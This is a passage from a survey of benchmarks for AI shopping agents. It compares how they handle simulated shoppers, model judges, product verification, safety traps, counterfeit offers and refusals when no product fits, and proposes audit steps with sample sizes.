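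Hao and colleagues also tested a separate verification step. After the search, the same model checks each product it found against its list of requirements and moves the confirmed ones to the top. The table shows how often, in per cent, at least one of the first three recommendations was suitable. The last column shows how often the candidates (the search results and the agent's original picks) included a suitable product.

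| Model | Without verification | With verification | Suitable candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.4 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.1 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 49.5 | 65.4 | 73.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had a suitable candidate in 76.5% of conversations but recommended one in only 65.4%. Verification recovered more than half of that difference. In the tray example, the agent had found a suitable tray but left it out of its final selection, and verification restored it. In most of the remaining failures, Claude had no suitable candidate, which rechecking can't fix.

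Verification can't correct a misunderstanding either, because the agent checks products against its own list of requirements. If it wrongly thinks the shopper wants a kettle, it will check kettles against that list.

The researchers also counted how often the first three recommendations included a product that the annotators had verified by hand. This rate rose for nine of the ten models, so the gains don't simply reflect the judge's preferences.

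The evidence rule sometimes leads the judge to reject a good product. With verification, Qwen3.5-27B recommended a hand-verified product in 11.4% of conversations, but the judge found a suitable one in only 10.7%. The judge must therefore have rejected hand-verified products in at least two conversations, perhaps because the frozen listings lacked details the annotators had seen.

Unlike Visa's test, the benchmark can't show whether an agent would admit that no product fits, because every conversation has a suitable product and the agent's instructions are to keep searching until it can recommend something.

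### Finding products on the open web

An agent can't detect a false specification just by reading a listing carefully. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has agents search the open web, where they can compare a shop's description with the manufacturer's data or an independent review. The researchers, at ByteDance, worked with 35 shopping experts to produce 145 questions, of which 97 ask for products and 48 contain a safety trap.

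In one question, the shopper needs a gaming monitor that connects to a PlayStation, a PC and a MacBook, works in strong afternoon sun, rotates to portrait and fits a desk 60 cm deep. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a monitor that had most of the right features because its stand was too deep.

Experts and language models drafted detailed checks for each question, and human annotators corrected them. The annotators then collected candidate products from several sources and looked for evidence on each requirement. The products that passed form the answer list. For a question about a gaming mouse, three of 34 candidates passed.

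The answer score combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's recommendations that are on the list. Recall, $R$, is the share of the list that the agent recommends. The score, known as F1, is

$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}
$$

Suppose the list contains four monitors. An agent that recommends eight products, two of them on the list, has a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%, which gives a score of 33%. An agent that recommends two products, one of them on the list, also scores 33%, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%. Most shoppers would probably prefer the second agent, since half of its suggestions are right.

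The table gives results in per cent. The safety pass rate is the share of the 48 trap questions where the answer handles the danger properly.

| | Precision | Recall | Answer score | Safety pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.5 | 24.6 | 30.0 | 77.1 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 17.7 | 30.9 | 22.5 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5 | 26.0 | 17.8 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.3 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 28.3 |
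| GPT-4o | 8.1 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 12.5 |

### Why the experts scored only 30%

The experts scored low partly because their recall was low, at about a quarter of the listed products, slightly less than GPT-5.2's. The list combines products from agents' web searches, experts' suggestions and a search for similar products, so one person would struggle to reproduce it. Someone shopping for a monitor also has little reason to find every suitable model.

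Precision was also low, with more than 60% of the experts' recommendations missing from the list. Some of these may have been good products that the annotators never considered, because no list can cover the whole web, but others broke a requirement. A judge model also graded products against the checks without using the list. On average, the experts' products met 68% of the checks and GPT-5.2's met 52%.

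The experts' main advantage over GPT-5.2 was that they recommended fewer unsuitable products. Their precision was almost three times as high, which matters more to a shopper than the 12-point difference in answer scores.

The gap may still exaggerate how far the models are behind the experts, because the researchers removed questions that most of the tested agents answered correctly. This made the benchmark harder for the models, but perhaps less so for the experts. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

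A convincing explanation doesn't guarantee a suitable product. The judge found 92% of GPT-5.2's reasons valid and 91% of the experts', but GPT-5.2's products met far fewer of the checks than the experts' products did.

### Safety traps

In one trap question, a shopper wants a compact microwave that also steams and bakes, and mentions using stainless-steel baking pans. Metal can cause violent sparks in microwave mode. GPT-5 recommends combination ovens, with metal pans used only in the oven and grill modes. ChatGPT Deep Research recommends a Panasonic model and praises its stable baking tray, without warning about metal.

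Each trap question has one safety check, and a judge model decides whether the answer satisfies it. The experts passed 37 of the 48. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 17 over five runs, and its results typically varied by about three questions. The gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The microwave check is rather broad: it classes putting any metal container in a microwave as extremely dangerous, with no exception for the oven mode of a combination microwave. A judge that applied it literally could mark down GPT-5's more accurate advice.

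The safety pass rate measures whether the agent notices a danger, but not whether it warns people unnecessarily. An agent that added a long list of warnings to every answer might do well on the traps but be tiresome to use. Unnecessary warnings would show up if each trap were paired with a similar but harmless question, such as one from a microwave shopper who mentions only glass dishes.

### Counterfeits and false offers

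The runner from the earlier example wants shoes from an authorised seller. ShoppingBench has a filter for LazMall, Lazada's section for official stores. A LazMall label is better evidence than the "authentic" label in a ShopSimulator listing because it relies on the marketplace's vetting. But ShoppingBench only tests whether the agent can use the LazMall filter, not whether it can recognise a dishonest seller.

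MMShopBench's strict evidence rule doesn't solve the problem either. A counterfeiter can copy the photos and attributes of a genuine shoe, and the judge would then find support for every requirement. ShoppingComp's annotators use outside sources, but a manufacturer's website only describes the genuine product and can't show that a particular seller will send one.

In ComboShoppingBench, Li and colleagues compare eight shopping benchmarks on baskets, orders, budgets, coupons, explanations and the accuracy of the agent's claims. Their comparison doesn't cover authenticity either.

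A direct test could have two sellers listing the same shoe with identical descriptions, where only one seller is on the brand's list of authorised dealers. The agent would pass if it consulted the list and chose that seller. Some tasks should have no authorised seller, so that an agent can't pass by assuming one of the two must be authorised.

A trade press article, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), reports 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping runs with nine models. The models bought an "obviously fake" deal in 37% of runs, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did. If every model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

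Manic writes the "No Hacks" column in Search Engine Journal, a publication for search marketers, and the test comes from the No Hacks website, so the article isn't independent reporting. The test had thousands of runs, so the overall figure is unlikely to be due to luck, but the wording of the offer and the instructions could still affect it a lot. An agent told to find the lowest price has more reason to accept a suspicious discount than one told to shop carefully. The 37% also doesn't estimate how often real shoppers would be cheated, because that depends on how many fake deals their agents come across.

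Claude Opus's perfect record could mean that it recognised the fake, or that it avoids steep discounts in general. Offering each model a genuine bargain of the same size would help show which, since an agent that turns down both is avoiding steep discounts rather than recognising fakes.

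## Whether simulated shoppers and model judges can be trusted

Most of the scores so far depend on two language models besides the agent, one that plays the shopper and one that grades the result. The agent looks better than it is if the simulated runner mentions their wide feet before being asked, or if the judge accepts shoes that aren't waterproof. ShopSimulator, EComAgentBench and RealWorldShop each include their own checks, but none compares its simulated shopper with real people on a large scale. Most of the larger comparisons come from neighbouring fields.

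### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

One of these, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses τ-bench, the customer-service test that made repeated success a common measure. The researchers had 451 people play the customer across the test's 165 shop and airline tasks, then had 31 language models play the same role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

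GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. These simulated customers were more cooperative than people and tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once. The table compares GPT-4o's messages with those people wrote.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
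|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated shopper with an unnatural style can still produce realistic success rates. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates with each simulator to those with people. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1's style was closer to a person's. Success rates differed by 8.1 points between groups of people, so GPT-4o predicted them almost as well as another group of people would have.

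*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

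The tasks in both studies mostly involve existing orders and bookings, and the human participants were acting out instructions. People choosing a product with their own money may differ from simulated shoppers in other ways.

### Real shoppers and their simulated twins

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* comes closer to ordinary shopping. The researchers asked 40 people about their background, habits and personality, then had each of them complete two shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant Rufus, such as finding a high-resolution monitor for under $400. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then played a "digital twin" of each person and did the same tasks. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* gives these averages per session:

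| | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Characters written | 120 | 218 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The twins wrote more and looked around more, which gives a shopping assistant more information. They also rarely reported frustration, while one person complained that Rufus had got their gender wrong and shown them men's clothes. But the twins rated their satisfaction with the chosen product lower, at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for people.

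A person and their twin chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. This is weaker evidence against the twins than it seems, because many monitors are nearly interchangeable and the researchers didn't test how often a person would choose the same one twice.

Training simulated shoppers on real behaviour makes them more realistic. In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, RecVerse, on recorded sessions from an East Asian marketplace. RecVerse uses screenshots of the shop to decide whether to scroll, open a product, add it to the cart or buy it. When annotators compared its sessions with real ones, they judged the real session more realistic 74% of the time, compared with 98% for STA, an earlier simulator. A figure of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

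RecVerse still bought too little, with a purchase rate of 4.9% compared with 13.5% for real shoppers. Some untrained simulators bought too much, and RecAgent's purchase rate reached 64.3%. Overactive simulators can look accurate on the wrong measure. Agent4Rec, another overactive simulator, matched more of the real shoppers' choices than RecVerse did, but only because it interacted with so many products.

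RecVerse only browses, so these results don't show how well it would answer a shopping agent's questions.

### Shoppers who reveal too much

A simulated shopper that reveals a hidden requirement too early distorts results most in tests of whether the agent asks the right questions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 business tasks and changed only the model playing the user, which moved the average score by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of successful episodes, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it.

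Early disclosure had little effect on the score in that test, although the agent made about one fewer tool call in the successful episodes. It could matter much more in Visa's test, where uncovering the customer's needs is part of the grade.

Giving the simulated user a narrower role reduces such errors. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, found errors by the simulated user in 40% to 47% of conversations in the original τ-bench. The rate was 16% in a new set of telecom tasks that restricted what the user could do. The simulated user in *MultiVerse*, like the one in AppWorld-UL, can reveal only a fixed list of facts.

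Ping, Chen and Huang, in *Small Agents, Big Gains*, tried to correct these faults in long shopping conversations at Amazon. They found that a simulator with an ordinary prompt listed most of its requirements at the start, started talking like an assistant, and ended the conversation too soon. Their version fills in a table before each message. For every item on the shopping list, the table records the shortlisted products, the open questions and the current stage, from broad search to final fact-checking. The simulator can't end the conversation until it has marked every item as done.

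Two annotators rated 100 conversations from each version without knowing which was which. The table almost eliminated the assistant-like talk and led to more comparing, fact-checking and going back to earlier options. But the annotators agreed with each other only 74% of the time, and the researchers didn't compare either version with real customers. The new conversations averaged 10.6 turns, far more than the two messages people typically sent to Rufus. This may be partly because the shopping lists were longer than the Rufus tasks, but a simulated shopper that checks everything may also be more thorough than most customers. Ping and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator is too rational and doesn't capture the noise and spontaneity of real users.

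Telling a model to act more like a person can backfire. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks with a prompt based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

A good score on a test of simulators is only weak evidence that a simulator is reliable. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and tried four published methods for evaluating them. No method detected more than six. Some gave a better overall score to simulated users instructed to accept broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they were developed in response to these gaps, so they still need to be tested on faults the researchers didn't plan for.

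### Checks written by retail experts

A judge model needs criteria to grade against. In *Shopping Reasoning Bench* (Fan, Min and colleagues, 2026), retail experts wrote them. The benchmark has 525 shopping "missions", 293 of them multi-turn, with 10,863 checks, or about 21 per mission. The checks cover skills such as refining a preference, weighing a trade-off and confirming that two products are compatible.

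Each check is weighted by importance. Suppose an answer to the runner passes a check on shoe width with a weight of 3 and fails one on colour with a weight of 1. The weighted score would be 75%, compared with 50% if the checks counted equally. ShopSimulator's scores have no such weights.

Nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models had pass rates between 57% and 77%. In multi-turn missions, every model scored 13 to 29 points lower on optional checks, which reward advice beyond the basics, than on required ones. Performance also dropped by 4 to 18 points as conversations went on, though this may be partly because later messages were harder to answer.

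Grading nine models on all these checks takes nearly 98,000 decisions, too many for the experts to make by hand. But a model judge can misread even a well-written check. Ping and colleagues at Amazon had experts run 30 shopping missions, look for checks that the judge had misunderstood, rewrite them and try again. An expert who hadn't taken part then agreed with 94% of the judge's decisions. *CARTBench* (2026) has experts write checks for each case and links the judge's decisions to product evidence, which should make errors easier to trace.

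A judge's rare errors add up over a long list of requirements, just as an agent's do. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of the requirements a product met, a purchase that met all ten of its requirements would pass only 74% of the time.

### How judges go wrong

Judges are often too generous. Suppose an agent truly passes a share $p$ of its checks. The judge wrongly fails a share $m$ of those, and wrongly passes a share $f$ of the others. The published score is then

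$$
p(1 - m) + (1 - p)f
$$

A generous judge raises every score and narrows the gap between agents. It multiplies the gap by $1 - m - f$, where $m$ is the share of successes it wrongly rejects and $f$ is the share of failures it wrongly approves. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge wrongly approved 43% of the poor suggestions for improving a user interface. If a shopping judge wrongly approved 43% of failures and made no other errors, agents with true scores of 50% and 70% would get 71.5% and 82.9%.

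Adding one sentence that asked GPT-5.4 to be conservative raised its agreement with people from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with one another at 0.72. GPT-5.5 agreed with people at 0.59, so newer models may need less correction.

Whether a model judge scores too high or too low depends on what it is grading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as their human customers. It rated the agent as much more human-like than the customers did, but rated task success slightly lower.

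Grading by program avoids generosity but doesn't measure customer satisfaction. In the same study, people gave a rating of success to 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had failed, and a rating of failure or only partial success to 33% of those it had passed. The people aren't necessarily right, since a customer can't see every change an agent makes to an order, and τ-bench contains some faulty tasks.

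Researchers disagree about whether judge models are as good as human graders. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another, despite known biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and models from their own family. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) criticises a common way of making such comparisons, in which researchers combine several people's ratings into one label and compare only the judge with it. The paper instead held back one person's ratings, compared both that person and the judge with the rest, and found that the best judges did worse overall than the people. The data came from software engineering, but the same comparison would work for shopping advice.

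A judge's bias towards its own model family may be a smaller problem when answers are factual. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used a Qwen model to grade 16,800 answers to retail questions, some of them from Qwen models. Two independent judges regraded every answer, and the comparison showed no significant bias in Qwen's favour. This result may not carry over to judging whether an explanation is helpful, as in RealWorldShop, because that is more subjective.

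Recommendations also require some knowledge of how people shop. Amazon's work on a recommendation judge, *SAER*, gives two examples, how quickly people use up consumables and whether a durable good would be redundant. A refrigerator might suit a customer's tastes but still be a useless suggestion if they bought one last week.

### Script, controlled model or real people

No kind of test shopper is best in every respect:

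| Shopper | Repeatability | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Same reply to the same question | Low, and may miss a question with unexpected wording | Almost nothing |
| Language model with a fixed list of facts | Facts stay the same, wording varies | Understands most questions, but is usually too patient | Computing for each message |
| Real people | Varies from person to person | High, if they resemble the intended customers | Pay and recruitment |

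A controlled model suits most large tests of how well agents ask questions. In AppWorld-UL, the simulated user also labels which facts on its list each question asks for, so a program can check whether the agent asked for everything. Chen and colleagues therefore get natural conversation without a second model to grade the questions. Such a user is less suitable for studying persuasion or impatience, because its list of facts doesn't show when a real customer would give in or leave.

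Small tests with people are fairly cheap. Participants in the Rufus study earned $15.50 an hour and took 37.5 minutes to complete two shopping trips and the surveys, or just under $5 per trip. At that rate, testing all 14 models in ShopSimulator's hardest setting with people would cost about $91,000, but a few hundred trips would cost less than $2,000. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend running the full comparison with simulators and repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people.

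### An audit with sample sizes

An evaluator could check a shopping benchmark in six steps. The sample sizes below are rough estimates for a typical test, except where they come from a study.

1. **Read 200 conversations, spread evenly over the agents.** Mark each one in which the shopper reveals a requirement early, gives a wrong answer, or fails to answer a fair question. If 16% contain an error, as in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, a sample of 200 gives the rate to within about five points. A judge model can then go through the remaining conversations. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has a suitable prompt, which tells the judge to grade the simulated user against its hidden instructions and disregard how well the agent did.

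2. **Plant some faults.** Run 50 conversations with a shopper who reveals everything at once and 50 with one who accepts any product. If the reviewers or the judge model miss many of these, a clean result from the first step means little.

3. **Change the shopper.** Repeat the whole test with a model from another company as the shopper. A lead that disappears says more about the first shopper than about the agents.

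4. **Bring in people for about 160 conversations per agent.** This is enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8% in the τ-bench study. Include at least one strong and one weak agent, to see whether their order holds. Two agents would cost about $1,550 at the Rufus study's rate. Confirming a five-point lead of one agent over another would take roughly 1,500 conversations each, so people can't settle close contests cheaply.

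5. **Regrade 300 checks by hand.** Take one check per episode, half of them passes and half failures, so that both kinds of error show up. Two people should grade each check without seeing the judge's decision, with a third to settle disagreements. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, used a similar procedure on 300 answers and found its judge 92.7% accurate, with a margin of about three points. Compare the judge with each person individually as well as with the majority, and report how often the people agreed.

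6. **Regrade everything with a judge from another model family.** This costs far less than rerunning the conversations. If two agents swap places, the evaluator should report them as tied unless the hand-graded checks show which judge is right.

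## How the benchmarks differ and which failures they share

The same shopping trip can pass one benchmark and fail another, even when both have a realistic shopper and an accurate judge. Benchmarks differ in what the agent knows at the start, whether it has to ask questions, and whether buying nothing can be the right decision. The table compares eleven of them. A dash in the last column means no repeated runs are known.

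| Benchmark | Profile | Shopper | Asking scored? | How requirements are verified | What passes | May decline? | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopSimulator | Given at the start in two of four settings | Language model | No | Program | Every requirement met | No | Three, in the ROME tests |
| EComAgentBench | Behind a tool | Script | No | Judge model, fixed values | Target, or every check met | No | One run per task |
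| Shopping Companion Bench | In old conversations | Silent in the main test | No | Judge model | Every wanted feature, within budget | No | – |
| APeB | Viewing and buying history | None | No | Match with the real purchase | Purchased product ranked first | No | – |
| RealWorldShop | Partly visible | Language model | Yes | Judge model | Sound purchase decision | No | Five, averaged |
| AcCoRD (shopping) | None | Language model | No | Judge model | Every preference met, fallbacks included | No | – |
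| CoShop | None in the main test | Simulated, based on a real customer | No | Match with the target | Shopper picks the target | No | – |
| Visa | None mentioned | AI agent | Yes | Not explained in the announcement | Every need uncovered and the right decision | Yes | Three, scored together |
| ShoppingBench | None | None | No | Program | Every product right, deal valid | No | – |
| MMShopBench | Earlier conversation only | None | No | Judge model, strict evidence | Suitable product in the top three | No | – |
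| ShoppingComp | None | None | No | Product list and judge model | No pass mark for products | No | Five, averaged |

Only RealWorldShop and Visa grade whether the agent learns what it needs to know. In the other benchmarks with a shopper, a good question raises the agent's score only if it leads the agent to a better product.

### Three trips for the same shoes

The runner from the earlier example wants black shoes from an authorised seller but says so only when asked. On the first trip, the agent reads the profile, asks nothing and buys the blue pair from an unauthorised seller. On the second, it again asks nothing but happens to buy the target, a black pair from an authorised seller. On the third, it asks about both details, finds no pair that meets every requirement, and buys nothing.

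| Score | Flawed purchase | Lucky purchase | Justified refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShopSimulator, loose | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| ShopSimulator, strict | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| ShopSimulator, success | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| EComAgentBench, checks met | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| EComAgentBench, result | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Visa, result | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The flawed purchase fails on every benchmark. RealWorldShop's session judge would probably give the agent low marks for clarification and pacing, because it committed to a choice before asking about things that mattered. The judge would find little wrong with the agent's memory, since the agent forgot nothing the runner had said. In an actual RealWorldShop conversation, the runner could also reject the blue pair and explain why, and the judge could then check whether the agent suggested a black pair next.

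The lucky purchase would lose the same marks for clarification and pacing but score well on personalisation. The episode could still count as a success, because RealWorldShop judges the outcome separately. A reader who saw only the success rate would not know that the agent had guessed.

How often guessing works depends on the tasks, and it works less often when the shopper's preferences are unusual. Suppose half the pairs that meet the runner's other requirements are black, and four in five of those black pairs come from authorised sellers. An agent that asks nothing and picks at random from the full set would get both the colour and the seller right 40% of the time. If the runner wanted orange shoes and only one pair in ten was orange, with the same share from authorised sellers, the agent would be right 8% of the time.

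### When nothing fits

Every task in ShopSimulator and EComAgentBench has a target product, so an agent that finds nothing suitable has missed it and fairly gets a low score. But these benchmarks can't measure whether an agent would refuse when no product is suitable.

Both benchmarks also encourage agents to guess, and Du and colleagues explicitly tell the agent to make a best guess when it nears the step limit. Outside a test, that guess could cost the shopper money, and Roberts notes that it is still unclear who is liable when an agent makes a rogue purchase.

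RealWorldShop also has no suitable ending for a refusal, since a conversation succeeds only if it reaches a purchase decision. The session judge could give the careful runner's agent full marks for asking and remembering, but it would have no final recommendation to grade for personalisation. Yet Yang and colleagues designed their agent to search again or tell the shopper about the problem when no product meets the firm requirements. If the agent tells the shopper, the conversation counts as a success only if the shopper then agrees to something else.

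AcCoRD includes some preferences that can't be met. The agent can report the problem and learn what alternative would be acceptable. This tests a useful step between buying and giving up, but there is always an acceptable alternative to buy, so the agent never faces a task where it should buy nothing.

ShopSimulator and EComAgentBench could test refusals with fairly little extra work by running some tasks twice, once normally and once with every suitable product removed from the catalogue. Removing only the target wouldn't be enough, since 83 of the correct answers in EComAgentBench were products other than the target. An agent isn't checking properly if it buys in both versions, and is too cautious if it declines in both.

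### Failures that recur

| Failure | Example with the running shoes | Benchmarks that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | Never asks about colour | ShopSimulator, EComAgentBench, AcCoRD, CoShop, Visa |
| Asking but not using the answer | Hears "black" and suggests blue | RealWorldShop, ShopSimulator |
| Ignoring the profile | Buys size 41 | ShopSimulator, EComAgentBench |
| Over-reading the profile | Treats a brand bought once as a requirement | ShopSimulator, Shopping Companion Bench |
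| Keeping an outdated requirement | Keeps suggesting trail shoes after the runner switches to sandals | RealWorldShop |
| Buying before verifying | Trusts "waterproof" in the title | ShopSimulator, Shopping Companion Bench, ShoppingBench, MMShopBench, Visa |
| Inconsistency between runs | Buys the right pair once and the wrong pair next time | Visa |

A benchmark missing from a row may simply not test for that failure.

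Some of these failures overlap. An agent that buys blue shoes without checking the colour has both failed to ask and bought without confirming the details. In ShopSimulator's error analysis, the second label was far more common, so the low figure for failing to ask probably understates how serious the lack of questions was.

When an agent asks a question and gets no useful answer, the question may be poor or the simulated shopper may have misunderstood it. Du and colleagues audited 651 well-aimed questions that agents asked while a requirement was still hidden, and found that the simulated shopper's script failed to release the right answer in 24 cases (3.7%). The unanswered question about micro USB in the charger task therefore seems to be an exception, and most missed answers in EComAgentBench probably come from questions that were badly aimed or never asked.

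EComAgentBench offers few chances to observe over-reading, because the agent is supposed to look up the requirements in the profile rather than infer them.

Almost all the evidence on outdated requirements comes from one shopping benchmark, RealWorldShop, although studies outside shopping have found similar results. The difficulty varies with the kind of change. Without the extra controls or training, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 63% of episodes where the shopper made a requirement more specific, compared with 51% where a current need overrode a long-standing preference and 50% where the shopper rejected a recommendation. CoShop can't test this failure because Saracay and colleagues assume that a preference stays the same once the shopper has formed it.

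Agents can fail to verify by skipping a check or by going ahead after a check finds nothing. In EComAgentBench, agents recommended a product but failed the check on a review opinion 376 times. They skipped searching that product's reviews in only 26 of these cases. In 164, they searched but found no matching text. In the other 186, they retrieved some text, but Du and colleagues found evidence for the opinion in only 28 of the 104 they audited.

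Most of these agents had therefore tried to verify the opinion, but they had to recommend something regardless of what they found. By contrast, Yu and colleagues traced many of GPT-5's failures on Shopping Companion Bench to attributes the model had never verified.

Consistency is the least tested of these problems. Only Visa scores repeated attempts together, and in its tests models often failed scenarios they had already passed. RealWorldShop runs each episode five times but publishes only the average, which doesn't show whether an agent fails the same episodes each time.

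EComAgentBench runs each task only once per model, so it can't measure consistency and its close rankings are uncertain. GPT-5.4 finished ahead of Kimi K2.6 by about four tasks out of 662, and a second run could easily reverse their order.

### Is asking or remembering the weaker skill?

The benchmarks disagree most clearly on this question. In RealWorldShop, the general models scored much higher on clarification than on state tracking. Yang and colleagues conclude that forgetting drives shoppers away more than poor questioning does.

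Using ShopSimulator, Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare single-turn episodes, where the agent reads a profile, with multi-turn episodes, where it has no profile and has to ask for the information. Ten of thirteen models did better with the profile, DeepSeek-R1 did equally well in both, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better in conversation. These counts exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro because of the error in its results. The researchers infer that keeping up a series of clarifying questions is harder than interpreting fixed preferences.

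In EComAgentBench, six of the seven models met slightly fewer of the profile checks than of the question checks. This seems to support RealWorldShop, but one kind of check may be easier to meet than the other. For example, an agent that ignored both requirements would choose a product with at least 3.5 stars more often than a product in an unusual colour.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "remembering" for different tasks. A ShopSimulator profile stays the same throughout the episode, whereas in RealWorldShop the agent must track requirements spread over many messages, some of which replace earlier ones. Reading that a runner takes size 42 is much easier than recalling that they wanted trail shoes, switched to sandals and rejected the first pair.

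The benchmarks also differ in how they score an agent's questions. RealWorldShop gives credit for a sensible question even if the agent later doesn't use the answer well. ShopSimulator has no separate score for questions, so its multi-turn success rate falls whether the agent fails to ask, forgets the answer or searches badly. Wang and colleagues' comparison is therefore good evidence that shopping through a conversation is hard, but weaker evidence that asking questions is the hardest part.

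The benchmarks also differ in when their simulated shoppers reveal requirements. ShopSimulator's shopper is told not to volunteer details. RealWorldShop's shopper can reveal a requirement when the agent asks, when the episode's plan calls for it, or when a recommendation violates it. An agent may need to ask fewer questions in RealWorldShop, but it has more corrections to remember.

I think RealWorldShop has the better evidence on remembering, mainly because giving an agent a written record and other controls raised its success rate while barely changing its clarification score. Asking still matters, because an agent can't remember an answer it never requested, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely asked anything in EComAgentBench.

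A more direct test would use the same shopping tasks in four versions. The shopper would either volunteer each hidden requirement during the conversation or reveal it only when asked, and the agent would either be given an accurate running list of requirements or have to keep its own. A larger gain in success from volunteering would mean that the agent has more trouble asking about requirements than remembering them, while a larger gain from the list would mean the opposite. The result could well differ between models that ask often and those that hardly ask.

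### Other disagreements

The benchmarks also differ in how much an agent should ask. In RealWorldShop, the agent is instructed to ask an impatient shopper at most one targeted clarifying question before moving forward, whereas Visa requires the agent to uncover every need. An agent that follows the RealWorldShop instructions might ask the runner about colour, recommend a suitable black pair and never learn about the seller condition, so it would fail Visa's test.

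CoShop allows 20 questions, a limit Saracay and colleagues base on earlier estimates of how many questions people tolerate before giving up. The right number probably depends on the purchase and the person.

Stored information helps some agents in ShopSimulator and hurts others, but both models tested with a customer's history in CoShop did worse with it. Task design could explain this difference. ShopSimulator moved preferences from the request into the profile, so the profile contains clues to the target. CoShop uses real purchases and treats a feature as one the shopper needs help with when their purchase history shows no particular liking for it.

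If the target product in CoShop is blue and the customer has never bought anything blue, an agent that relies on the purchase history will search for the wrong colour. This is a useful test of whether the agent keeps talking to the shopper, but a poor measure of how much purchase histories help with routine shopping.

### Why pass rates can't be ranked against each other

GPT-5 succeeded in 24% to 41% of episodes in ShopSimulator (depending on the setting), 40% in EComAgentBench, 64.5% in Shopping Companion Bench and 71% in RealWorldShop. Because the benchmarks use different tasks and define success differently, these figures don't show that GPT-5 handles changing requirements better than fixed ones.

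A longer list of requirements can by itself make a task much harder, because even a small chance of error on each one adds up. Single-item tasks in Shopping Companion Bench average two wanted features, whereas EComAgentBench tasks average ten checks.

Scores also depend on the choice of products and tasks, and on the limits placed on the agent. ShopSimulator surrounds the target with about 120 similar products, while ShoppingComp leaves out questions that most of the tested agents answered correctly. Some tests accept any suitable product, but CoShop and APeB accept only one. Du and colleagues estimate that stopping after 50 tool calls instead of 100 would lower accuracy by 3.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0 points for Kimi K2.6, without changing the ranking.

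Human performance also differs between benchmarks. People picked the product the shopper bought in 40% of APeB's cases with an explicit query, while human experts succeeded in 59.6% of WebShop tasks. A score of 38% is therefore close to human performance on those APeB cases but well below it on WebShop.

Benchmarks can give the same pass rate for opposite behaviour. An agent that made each of the three running-shoes trips once would pass on one trip under each of ShopSimulator, EComAgentBench and Visa. The passing trip would be the lucky purchase under the first two and the refusal under Visa.

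The models' ranking could also change if agents had to ask about requirements that the shopper reveals only when asked, as they apparently must to pass Visa's test. Claude Opus 4.6 led EComAgentBench with 57.1% but questioned the shopper in at most 20% of tasks. Each task has two such requirements on average, so Opus could pass no more than about 20% under this rule. GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task and could keep its full score of 47% if those questions uncovered the right requirements.
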